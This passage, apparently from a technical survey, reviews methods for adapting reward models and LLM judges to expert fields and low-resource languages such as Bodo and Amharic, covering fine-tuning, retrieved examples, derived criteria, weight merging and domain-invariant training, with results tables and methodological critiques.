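P is the probability the model gives to the labelled answer, and the score gap is the difference between the model's internal scores for the letters A and B. The first term on the right is the Bradley-Terry loss, which always falls as the gap grows, while the second term rises. With ε at 0.1, the total is lowest at a gap of about 2.2, where P is 0.9, so training stops pushing the scores apart there. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this loss raised accuracy on RewardBench from 82.1% to 83.6%.

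To test adaptation, the developers fine-tuned GRAM on up to 10,000 pairs of summaries. They also compared different kinds of first-stage training, each followed by fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs. The table shows the results of both experiments.

| Starting point | Summary labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with no preference training | 5,000 | 56.5% |
| First stage on 100,000 general answer pairs, no summaries | 5,000 | 67.4% |
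| First stage on 100,000 general answer pairs, some summaries | 5,000 | 71.6% |
| First stage on 100,000 pairs of summaries | 5,000 | 74.7% |
| Complete GRAM | 3,000 | 75.6% |
| Reward model trained on the full dataset | 92,000 | 77.8% |

With about 3% of the labels, the complete GRAM achieved 92% of the full model's improvement over guessing. It did better with 3,000 target labels than any variant did with 5,000, probably because it had four times as much first-stage data and had also learned from general preference labels.

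The fourth row is useful for a team with few labels but plenty of prompts. Unlabelled pairs of summaries raised accuracy by 7.3 points compared with unlabelled pairs from other tasks. A team could have existing models write many unlabelled answers about cardiology quite cheaply. For Amharic, the benefit would depend on how well those models write it.

The first row probably makes the plain language model look worse than it is. If the published baseline settings applied here, the model made one pass through its 5,000 labels in batches of 256, which gave it only about 20 updates. The settings for adapting GRAM specify two passes, or about 40 updates. A fair test would train both until they stopped improving.

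The developers repeated the adaptation test with harmlessness pairs from a dataset of 42,000. They conclude that 1,000 to 3,000 labels are enough to train a high-quality reward model for either summarisation or harmlessness. But both are ordinary English tasks that a general chat model already handles, and neither requires the model to learn a new language or specialist facts.

In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested a successor on science and code. This model also writes out its reasons, which it learned to do partly from its own verdicts on unlabelled answers. With 1,000 science labels, it was 17.1 points more accurate than a plain language model trained on the same labels. However, the science and code labels came from HelpSteer3, which the researchers had already used to train the generalist. Their version had 40,500 examples and seems to be the full dataset, so GRAM-R² had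 probably seen those science labels before it was adapted. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a generalist would adapt to an unfamiliar field.

### GFRIEND and the use of several judgments per label

Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, start from an ordinary chat model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and try to get more training signal from each of about 3,000 labelled pairs. After training the model on examples of written reasoning, they have it judge each pair several times without seeing the label, varying the prompt and the random settings so that its reasoning differs. They then check each verdict against the human label and match every correct judgment with every incorrect one, so two correct judgments out of five give six training pairs. In each, the model learns to prefer the reasoning that led to the right verdict.

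The number of training pairs depends on how hard the original pair is for the model. If each of five judgments independently has probability p of being correct, the expected number is:

5 × 4 × p × (1 − p)

This is 5 when p is 0.5, but only 1.8 when p is 0.9. A pair that the model always gets right or always gets wrong produces no training pairs. The method therefore cannot use a label that corrects an error the model makes every time, such as preferring an outdated treatment recommendation, though such labels may be the most valuable ones an expert can provide.

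GFRIEND also gives more weight to some training pairs than to others. It measures how confidently the model wrote each judgment, from the probabilities of the words, and sorts the judgments into four levels. A confident correct judgment gets 2 and a hesitant correct one 1, while a hesitant wrong judgment gets −1 and a confident wrong one −2. The weight of a training pair is:

weight = ln(1 + e^(α × difference in level))

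When α is 1, the weight is 4.0 for a pair of confident judgments and 2.1 for a pair of hesitant ones, so training puts the most weight on reversing confident mistakes.

The researchers trained one judge on general English preferences and another on questions and answers from the medical advice site iCliniq, most of them from a single specialty or disease area.

| Judge | Target labels | RewardBench | Medical pairs |
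|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 65.0% | 51.0% |
| Bradley-Terry classifier on Llama 3 8B | 3,000 | 61.2% | 68.0% |
| GFRIEND on Llama 3 8B | 3,000 | 80.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | None | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | None | 80.1% | 81.0% |

The medical result is the best evidence here that a few thousand labels can turn a poor judge into a useful one in an expert field. Fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from about chance to about the level of GPT-4o. Its 2-point lead over GPT-4o is less than one standard error on 500 test pairs, so the two are effectively tied.

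It is less clear what the judge learned, because Zhao and colleagues do not explain where the rejected medical answers came from. If doctors wrote the accepted answers and a language model wrote the rejected ones, a judge could score well by recognising doctors' writing style. Pairing two doctors' answers, one with a clinical error, would test medical judgment better.

The gain from weighted training is also surprisingly large. In a test that appears to use the same medical pairs, the complete method scored 83.9%. Replacing the weighted training with standard DPO lowered this by almost 18 points to 66.2%, slightly below the Bradley-Terry classifier's 68.5%. Yet with α at 1, the weighting gives the most important pairs less than twice the weight of the least important ones. The general classifier also scored below 50% on two other tests, worse than guessing, which suggests that something went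 wrong in its training. GFRIEND's advantage over ordinary training may therefore be smaller than the table shows.

### JudgePanel and 200 to 500 labels

Qian and colleagues start with an already strong judge and use even fewer target labels. They have a panel of large language models discuss each labelled pair. Each model first gives a verdict with its reasons. If the verdicts differ, the models read one another's arguments and may revise their verdicts. If they still disagree, a final judge decides. The researchers keep the written discussion only if its verdict matches the label, then train a single 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write all sides of such a discussion.

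They first trained this judge on about 8,500 discussions of general chat, then applied reinforcement learning. For each new domain, they collected 200 to 500 more discussions and trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter.

| Test | Before adaptation | After adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 74.5% | 77.9% | 3.5 points |
| RewardBench | 91.3% | 93.3% | 2.0 points |
| RM-Bench | 87.5% | 90.0% | 2.5 points |
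| PPE | 45.6% | 46.7% | 1.1 points |

All four "domains" are general benchmarks that mix subjects such as chat, maths and code. The gains show that a few hundred examples can fit a judge to the kind of pairs in a particular test, but not that they can teach it law or Swahili. Some of the labels also didn't come from human preferences, because some source datasets had only a correct answer to each question and the researchers had another language model write wrong ones.

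Training each adapter took about five minutes on eight H200 graphics processors, compared with about 24 hours on the same hardware for the general judge. The team also has to run the panel, whose models have 260 billion parameters in total, on every labelled pair. The finished judge took 1.5 minutes to judge 100 pairs because it writes a discussion for each verdict, compared with 1.0 minute for a 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons in a single voice.

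Training on the discussions seems to help more than training on the labels alone. On the general chat data, training the Qwen3 model only on labels raised its RM-Bench accuracy from 72.3% to 76.3%, while training it on discussions raised it to 83.8%. Some of this gain comes from distillation, since much larger models wrote the discussions.

A specialised project that keeps only discussions that reach the right verdict needs more labels than the final number of examples. If the panel is right 80% of the time, 500 discussions require 625 labels. More seriously, the filter discards every label where the panel's verdict differs from the expert's. In a field where large models make the same mistake, those are the labels that could have corrected it. A team could prompt the panel to explain the expert's verdict in such cases, although it might then produce a plausible but wrong reason.

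### How many labels a project needs

With very few labels, adjusting a judge's output may work better than fine-tuning the judge. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits a small statistical model that predicts the human score from the probabilities the judge gives each score. Both this model and ordinary logistic regression consistently improved on the original judge, while putting labelled examples in the prompt worked poorly. This kind of correction would suit the Igbo judge that ranked answers well but scored them too high. It could help much less with a judge that ranked answers in the wrong order.

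A few hundred labels can also train a linear probe that labels more pairs. Galatolo and Beloucif found that this began to help at about 100 labels. Policies trained directly on human labels did better than policies trained on labels from a 500-label probe only once there were somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels, so the probe made 500 labels roughly as useful as two to five times as many. They tested this on general English data, and a probe depends on how well the language model already represents the differences that matter.

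Qian and colleagues found that a judge that already performed well gained some benefit from 200 examples, with diminishing returns after 500. The results for GRAM and GFRIEND suggest that 1,000 to 3,000 labels can produce larger improvements when the starting model is weak. These figures are a reasonable first estimate of how many labels to collect in a well-resourced language. Nobody has measured a comparable learning curve for a low-resource language, where the base model may also have to learn to understand the language of the answers.

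A small project may struggle to tell whether fine-tuning has worked. If the adapted judge is 2 points more accurate than the original and the two disagree on 10% of pairs, the team would need about 1,000 test pairs for the gain to reach two standard errors. Most of JudgePanel's improvements are about this size, so the team would need more labels to detect such an improvement than to produce it.

### Which pairs to label

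In active learning, a developer uses the current reward model to choose the next pairs of answers to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours pairs with nearly equal scores, because that is where the model is least sure which answer is better. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, instead recommend varied pairs with moderate differences in score. Each approach outperformed earlier selection methods in its own paper's experiments.

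A simplified reward model helps to reconcile them. Suppose it judges answers by a single feature, such as level of detail, and has to learn how much weight to give it. In statistical theory, the information in one label is then:

information = P × (1 − P) × (difference in the feature)²

P is the probability that the first answer wins. For two answers that differ by a given amount, a label is most informative when P is 0.5. But if the model's only feature is detail, answers with equal scores are equally detailed, so comparing them reveals nothing about how much detail matters. If the model's current weight on detail is 1, a difference of 1 gives 0.20 units of information, a difference of 2.4 gives 0.44, and a difference of 6 gives only 0.09 because the result is almost certain. Real reward models use thousands of features, so two very different answers can have equal scores. Such pairs are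 good to label, unlike pairs of near-copies.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) selects pairs from a pool of answers and reports better reward models and policies than with fixed selection rules, across several prompt sources. It leaves datasets for expert fields and low-resource languages to future work. Active selection could have a particular weakness there because it relies on the model's uncertainty. If a general reward model confidently prefers a clear answer with the wrong dose, it will not mark that pair as uncertain, so a doctor may never see it. Labelling some pairs at random, or letting the doctor choose some, would help uncover such mistakes.

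Annotators also disagree more about pairs that are close in quality, but their disagreement is useful information. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement between annotators as a sign of how strong a preference is. It matched the accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry training on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, with about 30% fewer pairs. At that rate, 700 pairs would give the same accuracy as 1,000, but a team that hired a second annotator only to measure agreement would need 1,400 judgments instead of 1,000. The method makes most sense for a project that already collects several opinions on each pair and would otherwise keep only the majority vote.

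## Adapting without preference pairs from the target language or domain

Fine-tuning and distillation both train on pairs of answers in the target language or field, labelled by people or a stronger model. A team working in Bodo, a language of north-east India, may have no such pairs and no model that reads Bodo well enough to label any. The team may still have other material, such as single answers marked good or bad, a description of what a good answer contains, an existing language model trained on the subject, or unlabelled text.

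### Choosing examples for the prompt

A classifier trained on English can rank answers wrongly in a low-resource language. *Relic* translated the question "Can you teach me to hotwire cars?", a safe answer and an unsafe answer into Hindi and Bodo. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45, against −3.64 for the safe one).

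That example was typical. The Skywork classifier and a 3-billion-parameter classifier averaged 52.7% accuracy on three preference datasets translated into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, which is barely better than guessing.

One remedy is to put a few labelled examples before the question, without retraining the classifier. Random examples did not help, perhaps because developers train classifiers on ordinary conversations rather than prompts full of labelled examples. *Relic* therefore trains a retriever, a small model that chooses which examples to show.

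The retriever needs 1,000 answers in the target language, each with a label of good or bad. Nobody has to write two answers to the same question or compare them. It also needs 5,000 labelled answers in a related language with more data, such as Hindi or Bengali. Training then goes through these steps for each Bodo answer:

- The retriever finds the 25 good and 25 bad Hindi examples that most resemble the Bodo answer, which makes 625 possible pairs of one good and one bad example.
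- The reward model scores the Bodo answer 625 times, each time with a different pair in the prompt.
- If the Bodo answer is good, the best pair is the one that gives it the highest score. If it is bad, the best pair is the one that gives it the lowest.
- The retriever learns to rate the best pair as a closer match to the Bodo answer than the other 624.

The loss for the last step is:

loss = −ln(e^(match of best pair) ÷ sum of e^match over all 625 pairs)

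If all 625 pairs match equally well, the loss is ln 625, or about 6.4. It approaches zero as the best pair matches increasingly better than the others. Once trained, the retriever picks eight examples for each new answer. The table gives average accuracy over the four languages and two classifiers. The third column is for EPR, an earlier method that trains a retriever to find relevant examples but not contrasting ones.

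| Dataset | No examples | Random examples | EPR | *Relic* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 52.4% | 51.8% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| HH-RLHF (general chat) | 54.4% | 53.4% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| WebGPT (factual questions) | 51.1% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 62.6% |

Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of dataset, language and classifier, by 12.3 points on average. The paper highlights a gain of 12.8 points in Bodo, from the smaller classifier on WebGPT, which is close to that average. It also highlights a gain of 24.2 points in Santali, which is the largest of the 24 and partly due to a very low starting accuracy. The Skywork classifier had scored 43.8% on the Santali safety pairs, so reversing all its choices would have given 56.2%.

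Training the retriever on contrasting pairs and adding examples from related, better-resourced languages improved results by about the same amount. On the safety pairs, the Skywork classifier averaged 57.8% with EPR and examples from the target language only. Contrasting pairs raised this to 64.3%, the added languages to 64.1%, and both together to 68.1%.

It is less clear that the classifier learns anything from the examples. The retriever selects them using both the question and the answer, so the two answers in a test pair get different examples. In training, it learned to find examples that raise the scores of good answers and lower the scores of bad ones. To do that for a new answer, it has to predict whether the answer is good. The retriever may therefore have become a small Bodo classifier, with the examples only passing its predictions to the larger model. Showing the same eight examples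 with both answers would test this. Training an ordinary classifier on the same 1,000 labels would also test it, and would take less compute than training the retriever, which needs 625,000 scores from the reward model for one pass through its training data.

All the data, including the test pairs, were machine-translated from English and then reviewed by people, so the results reflect the preferences of English-speaking annotators rather than Bodo speakers. The Hindi and Bodo examples also come from the same English datasets, which makes close matches easier to retrieve. Hindi examples might match questions from real Bodo users less closely. An accuracy of 65% is too low for most uses, although annotators disagree enough on HH-RLHF that even a good model could not score much higher on it.

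### Examples or reasoning first

A judge can also use examples, or it can reason before giving its verdict, which a classifier can't do. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on RewardBench with small Qwen3 models, which can answer either directly or after written reasoning. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy and how much computation it used relative to the plain prompt.

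| Prompt | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| With seven labelled examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| With written criteria | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| With a reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
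| Reasoning before the verdict | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Seven examples raised the average by 4.5 points and multiplied the computation by eight, because the judge then reads eight comparisons instead of one. Reasoning raised it by 10.5 points with less than twice the computation. The difference in running cost is probably smaller than the difference in computation. If the seven examples never change, a server can process them once and store the result, whereas a judge has to generate new reasoning for every comparison, one token at a time.

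Reasoning also made the judge more consistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the judge gave the same verdict in 91% of cases with reasoning, compared with 83% without it. On a sample of M-RewardBench, reasoning raised accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%, so the benefit extends beyond English.

Safety is the exception, with written criteria beating reasoning by almost eight points. Jayarao and colleagues wrote separate criteria for each part of RewardBench, and those for safety spell out what a proper refusal contains and penalise refusing harmless requests. A judge can't work out such a policy by reasoning, because the policy is a choice somebody made. The same is true of a hospital's rules on what a chatbot may tell patients. But criteria written for one benchmark tend to suit that benchmark, so the 95.3% somewhat overstates how well they would work elsewhere.

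Examples can even make stronger judges less accurate. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave five examples to each of six judges, from Qwen3-8B to Claude Sonnet 4. Average accuracy on four English benchmarks fell by 1.0 to 2.5 points for five of the judges and rose by 0.9 points for GPT-4o. A capable judge can already do the task, and the examples may only interfere.

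It is unclear how far this carries over to a language the judge handles poorly. Jayarao and colleagues' smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on Chat-Hard and safety even with reasoning, so reasoning does not make up for missing ability. A large model may have the same problem in Bodo. Examples might help more there than in English, since *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* cites evidence that judges of translations in low-resource languages are unreliable without them.

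### The best prompt depends on the judge

Guidance on prompts also transfers poorly from one judge to another. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* tests nine kinds of prompt with four open judges in 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource, and collects more than a million scores. The choice of judge explains 8.7% of the variation in scores, the choice of prompt only 1.2%, and the interaction between the two another 5.6%. A prompt's effect therefore depends far more on the judge it is used with than on how well the prompt works across judges.

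Compared with a basic English prompt, instructions in the language of the answer raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 on a five-point scale, but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 on the same texts. In Yoruba, Aya's scores fell by 2.16 points. Most of the texts were human-written references, which deserve high scores, so a fall that large suggests Aya became less accurate. Gemma's rise is harder to interpret because its scores with the basic prompt were unusually low.

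Comparisons with human ratings are better evidence. The table shows how well each judge's scores correlated with human scores for about 12,600 translations involving African languages.

| Prompt | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert role for the task and language | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| English instructions | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
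| Instructions in the target language | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Translate into English, then judge | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Of these four options, target-language instructions worked best for Gemma and worst for Aya. Anugraha and colleagues' finding that mR3 judges work best with English instructions therefore does not apply to all judges. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so poor wording may partly explain Aya's weaker results with them.

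Telling the judge to act as an expert evaluator is the safest starting point here, since it came first or second with every judge. Translating into English first did badly, but this test puts it at a disadvantage because an English version of a Yoruba translation no longer shows whether the Yoruba was fluent. Fluency matters less when the question is whether an answer gives sound advice. Even the best correlation is below 0.5, so none of these models judged single translations reliably with any prompt. Human ratings in low-resource languages were available only for translation, so the other tasks remain unchecked.

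### Deriving written criteria from 70 pairs

Written criteria worked well for safety because the people writing them knew what to include. Experts often find it easier to say which answer is better than to explain why, so several methods infer a list of criteria from their choices. These methods still need preference pairs, but only a few dozen.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) posed the problem of finding a short list of principles from which a language model can reconstruct people's choices. In its method, a model proposes principles that would explain each choice. The method then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests those against the data and discards any that predict poorly. A weakness is that some proposed principles fit only one conversation. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a principle that favours the answer engaging with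 the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce.

Xie and colleagues add an initial check in which Qwen3-32B writes criteria to explain the human choice in each pair, then judges the pair by those criteria. If its judgment differs from the human choice, it revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. On pairs from HelpSteer3, its judgments matched the human choice 86% of the time at first and 96% after revision.

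The next step removes repetition. A second model turns each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings have similar vectors. The method then adds criteria one at a time, choosing whichever most increases this measure of variety:

variety = ½ × ln det(I + EᵀE ÷ (ε² × number of criteria))

E is the matrix of vectors, I is the identity matrix, and det is the determinant, which grows as the vectors point in more varied directions. The constant ε is 0.5. For vectors of length 1, a single criterion gives a variety of 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80, while adding a completely unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. The researchers fed in ten pairs at a time and stopped when two batches in a row added almost nothing, which happened after 70 pairs. By then they had about 60 criteria, which they grouped under five headings, including factual accuracy, compliance with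 the request, and clarity.

| Judge | No criteria | Five examples | *Inverse Constitutional AI* | Xie and colleagues' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 79.3% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3% | 85.2% | 87.8% | 88.9% |

Good criteria gave a capable judge a modest gain of about 2.5 to 4 points, averaged over RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Repeating the whole process with different pairs changed the results by a few tenths of a point, so the gain is not due to a lucky sample.

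Xie and colleagues also conclude that 70 pairs can replace about 370,000 times as many, because Qwen3-8B with their criteria beats a Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier of the same size trained on 26 million pairs. But Qwen3-8B already averaged 81.8% without any criteria, compared with 82.0% for the classifier, so most of the judge's ability to recognise good answers came from its own training, not from the 70 pairs. The judge also voted up to ten times on each question, while a classifier scores each answer once. The Llama-based version of the same Skywork classifier averaged 90.9%, higher than any judge in the table.

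Criteria do little to improve a weak judge. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.8% on RewardBench 2 without them and 45.4% with them. Criteria direct a judge to things it can already recognise, so a judge that cannot detect a grammatical error in Tigrinya will gain little from an instruction to look for one.

How well the method would suit an expert field depends on which pairs it starts from. Criteria from general chat raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on RM-Bench by 6.6 points in chat, but by only 2.6 in maths and 2.1 in code. These criteria resemble the generic ones that did little for legal judges. Seventy pairs from lawyers might produce more specific criteria. Xie and colleagues suggest deriving criteria from specialised data, but their experiments use only general English benchmarks.

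A list also leaves open what to do when its criteria conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principles in two ways, by giving a language model the whole list and by counting one vote per principle. The two procedures chose the same answer only 73% of the time. In medicine, the difference could be serious. If the criteria are clarity, completeness and a correct dose, a clear and complete answer with the wrong dose wins a simple vote by two to one. An expert who reviews the list should therefore also say which criteria override the others. Such a review is possible because a cardiologist can read and correct a list of 60 criteria, which they could not do with a model's 8 billion weights.

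### Merging a reward model with a model of the field

Criteria tell a judge what to look for but give it no new knowledge. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, add knowledge of a field to a classifier without training it further. They average its weights with those of a language model that someone has fine-tuned on that field:

merged weight = λ × weight in the domain model + (1 − λ) × weight in the reward model

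Both models must have started from the same base model, or their weights would not correspond. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.60 in a maths model and 0.54 in the reward model. With λ at 0.35, the merged weight is 0.561, which equals 0.50 plus 35% of the change from maths training and 65% of the change from preference training. The merged model keeps the reward model's scoring layer and drops the maths model's layer for predicting the next word.

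Examples of good answers are easier to find than preference pairs, and many fine-tuned models are free to download, so what DogeRM needs is often already available. The only target data it requires is a small test set for choosing λ. Lin and colleagues recommend a λ between 0.2 and 0.5.

They merged a reward model based on Llama 2 7B with two maths models, MetaMath and MAmmoTH, and with a code model of their own. The table shows accuracy on parts of RewardBench and the share of school maths problems for which the reward model picked a correct solution from 16 candidates.

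| Reward model | Maths pairs | Code pairs | Chat-Hard | Safety | Best of 16, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 68.2% | 78.9% | 47.6% | 44.6% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the small maths test set | 68.7% | 79.1% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 35.2% |
| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6% | 85.7% | 44.5% | 43.5% | 40.7% |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2% | 84.1% | 44.7% | 43.8% | 40.5% |
| Merged with the code model | 71.8% | 84.3% | 45.6% | 43.9% | – |

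Merging needs no training, yet it raised the accuracy of a Mistral-based reward model on the maths pairs from 55% to 85%. The practical benefit was smaller. When the reward models were used to choose among 16 solutions, merging added about 5 points for the Llama model and 2.4 for the Mistral one. The maths pairs may exaggerate the improvement because each contrasts a reference solution with a wrong one by GPT-4. The maths model was trained on many solutions written like the references, so merging may have helped the reward model to recognise their style. Choosing among 16 solutions from a single model is a fairer test because they differ less in style.

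Lin and colleagues argue that each model contributed knowledge of its own field. That holds for maths but not for code, where merging with MetaMath helped slightly more than merging with the code model. Some of the gain probably comes from a general improvement in following reasoning steps. When picking programs rather than maths solutions, the merged model scored 17.2%, no better than the original. The researchers had sampled the programs with very little randomness, so the 16 attempts may have been nearly the same, leaving little to choose from.

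The second row makes fine-tuning look worse than it is. The percentages imply that the small maths set has about 32 pairs, so the reward model received only four updates at the published settings of one pass in batches of eight. The comparison shows that 32 pairs are enough to choose λ, but it does not show that merging would beat fine-tuning on the few hundred or few thousand pairs a project might collect.

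In principle, a team could adapt a reward model to Amharic in the same way, by merging it with a version of its base model that had extra training on Amharic text. DogeRM keeps the vector unchanged for any token that only one of the two models has, which would help if the Amharic model had added tokens. Lin and colleagues tested only maths and code, and they name medicine, finance and law as fields still to try. Maths models mainly add reasoning skill to a reward model that can already process the language of the answers. An Amharic model would have to supply that language ability, and merging in 35% of its weight changes may not transfer a proportionate share of it.

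### Making source and target hard to tell apart

The last kind of material is unlabelled text, which even a small language usually has. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* introduces DIAL, which trains a classifier on English preference pairs and uses unlabelled answers in the target language, such as Korean, to shape the classifier's internal representations. The aim is to give good Korean answers representations similar to those of good English ones, so that the scoring layer trained on English also works on Korean.

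DIAL adds a second output, called the critic, next to the usual scoring layer. The critic gives each answer a number and learns to make the numbers for English answers as high as possible relative to those for Korean answers:

distance = average critic output for English − average critic output for Korean

A penalty limits how sharply the critic's output can change between similar representations, since it could otherwise make the distance as large as it liked. The language model underneath then learns to do two things at once:

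total loss = Bradley-Terry loss on English pairs + distance

Training alternates between the critic and the language model. The critic is trained to detect any remaining difference between the languages, and the language model is trained to remove it. If the critic can no longer distinguish the languages, the distance between them is near zero.

With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the developers tested DIAL on translated preferences from Reddit forums, where transfer from English had been weak. Ordinary training on English pairs gave an average accuracy of 62.0%, and DIAL gave 66.1%. Training on the translated pairs with their labels gave 65.9%, so in this test unlabelled target text helped about as much as labelled pairs. Training on labelled pairs in both languages did slightly better, at 67.9%.

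Translation made this case unusually easy because the Korean answers covered the same topics as the English ones, in the same proportions. Language was almost the only difference for training to remove. Real Amharic questions would also differ from Reddit posts in subject matter. Forcing the two sets to look alike could then blur distinctions that matter, for example by making an answer about cattle disease resemble one about landlords.

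DIAL can also use a few labels from the target domain. With 10 labelled pairs from a Chinese safety dataset and 130,000 unlabelled examples, it averaged 92%, compared with 84% for ordinary training on the 10 pairs and 63% for putting them in the prompt. However, the dataset is very easy. A classifier trained on all the labels scored 100%, so the safe and unsafe answers must fall into two obvious groups, and 10 labels may be enough to show which is which. Answers about cardiology will seldom be so easy to separate.

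DIAL worked less well when the task changed. Its developers trained it on ratings of short passages from student essays and tested it on whole essays. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.58, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training and 0.86 for training on labelled essays. Two simpler methods reached 0.57, and one of them used no target text.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* gives a mathematical reason to expect transfer. It bounds the error rate in the target domain:

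target error ≤ source error + ½ × K × distance

K limits how fast the reward can change as the answer changes. With a source error of 0.30, K at 1 and a distance of 0.1, the target error would be at most 0.35. But the distance compares the two sets of answers as wholes, regardless of which answers are good. If training placed the good Korean answers where the bad English ones lie, and the bad Korean answers where the good English ones lie, the distance would be zero, yet the classifier would rank every Korean pair the wrong way round. The bound therefore also needs the assumption that good Korean answers end up near good English ones.

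The developers acknowledge this danger with a toy example. In the source task, the model must find the one vegetable among several fruits, and in the target task, the one fruit among several vegetables. A model could match the two tasks' representations and learn the rule "not a fruit", which is always right in the source task and always wrong in the target task. The developers suggest more varied target data as a remedy, and add that training against a critic can be unstable.

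Something similar could happen between general chat and medicine if forum voters reward confident answers and doctors reward cautious ones. Unlabelled text cannot reveal such a reversal because it contains no information about what doctors prefer, but a small labelled test set can. With 100 pairs, the sampling error is about five points, which is too large to measure a four-point gain but small enough to detect a classifier that has learned the preference backwards.

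## What specialised judges lose elsewhere, and how they are combined

Most adaptation studies test a judge only on its target language or domain. A judge can improve there and get worse elsewhere, which matters to a team whose users also ask about other things. Training on a narrow dataset changes weights that the model used for other tasks, so it can lose earlier abilities, which researchers call forgetting. The judge can also learn quirks of the dataset, such as the layout of its prompts or a link between length and quality, that stop helping when the data change.

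### Four fine-tuned judges on each other's tests

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four early judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score a single answer, and Auto-J to do both. The last column gives correlations with reference scores, and the other columns show how often the judge matched the label.

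| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM, 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J, 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus, 13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 on Prometheus's own test, where the labels came from GPT-4, but failed on the other three. Much of that failure was due to the format. When Prometheus scored the two answers separately and the researchers compared the scores, it got 45% to 54% on the same tests. Auto-J, which could handle both formats and was one of the larger models, generalised best and even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

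The judges did worst on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in many of which the worse answer is longer or more fluent. They scored 17% to 47% on its four adversarial parts, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4. However, Huang and colleagues did not test the models these judges were fine-tuned from. Small models of that period might have failed on LLMBar even without fine-tuning, so the comparison with GPT-4 cannot show how much harm the fine-tuning did.

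A second experiment gives better evidence of what the judges had learned. Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier on JudgeLM's data and compared it with a judge trained on the same data that was about 20 times larger, at 7 billion parameters. The classifier scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, and the judge scored 82.4%. Their verdicts resembled each other much more than they resembled GPT-4's. The researchers conclude that a fine-tuned judge is a classifier for one task and makes little use of the larger model's abilities.

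They also argue that such judges no longer respond to instructions, but their results are mixed. Adding specific criteria to the prompt did not help Auto-J detect factual errors, but it raised its accuracy on safety pairs from 71.8% to 86.9%. Adding examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%, but GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 64.9%.

### Measuring what a judge has forgotten

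Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, measured forgetting by giving judges ordinary chat-model tasks. RISE-Judge, a 7-billion-parameter judge from the Qwen2.5 family, scored 44.2% on a test of following explicit instructions, compared with 73.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On difficult knowledge questions it was only 4 points behind. (If RISE-Judge started from the base version of Qwen2.5 rather than the instruction-tuned one, it may never have had some of the ability it seems to have lost.)

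A judge that follows instructions poorly is hard to adapt by changing its prompt. When researchers added a sentence telling judges to prefer the more detailed answer if both were correct, the 32-billion-parameter RISE-Judge lost almost 11 points on Chat-Hard, where one answer is wrong but tempting. It seems to have preferred the more detailed answer even when only one was correct.

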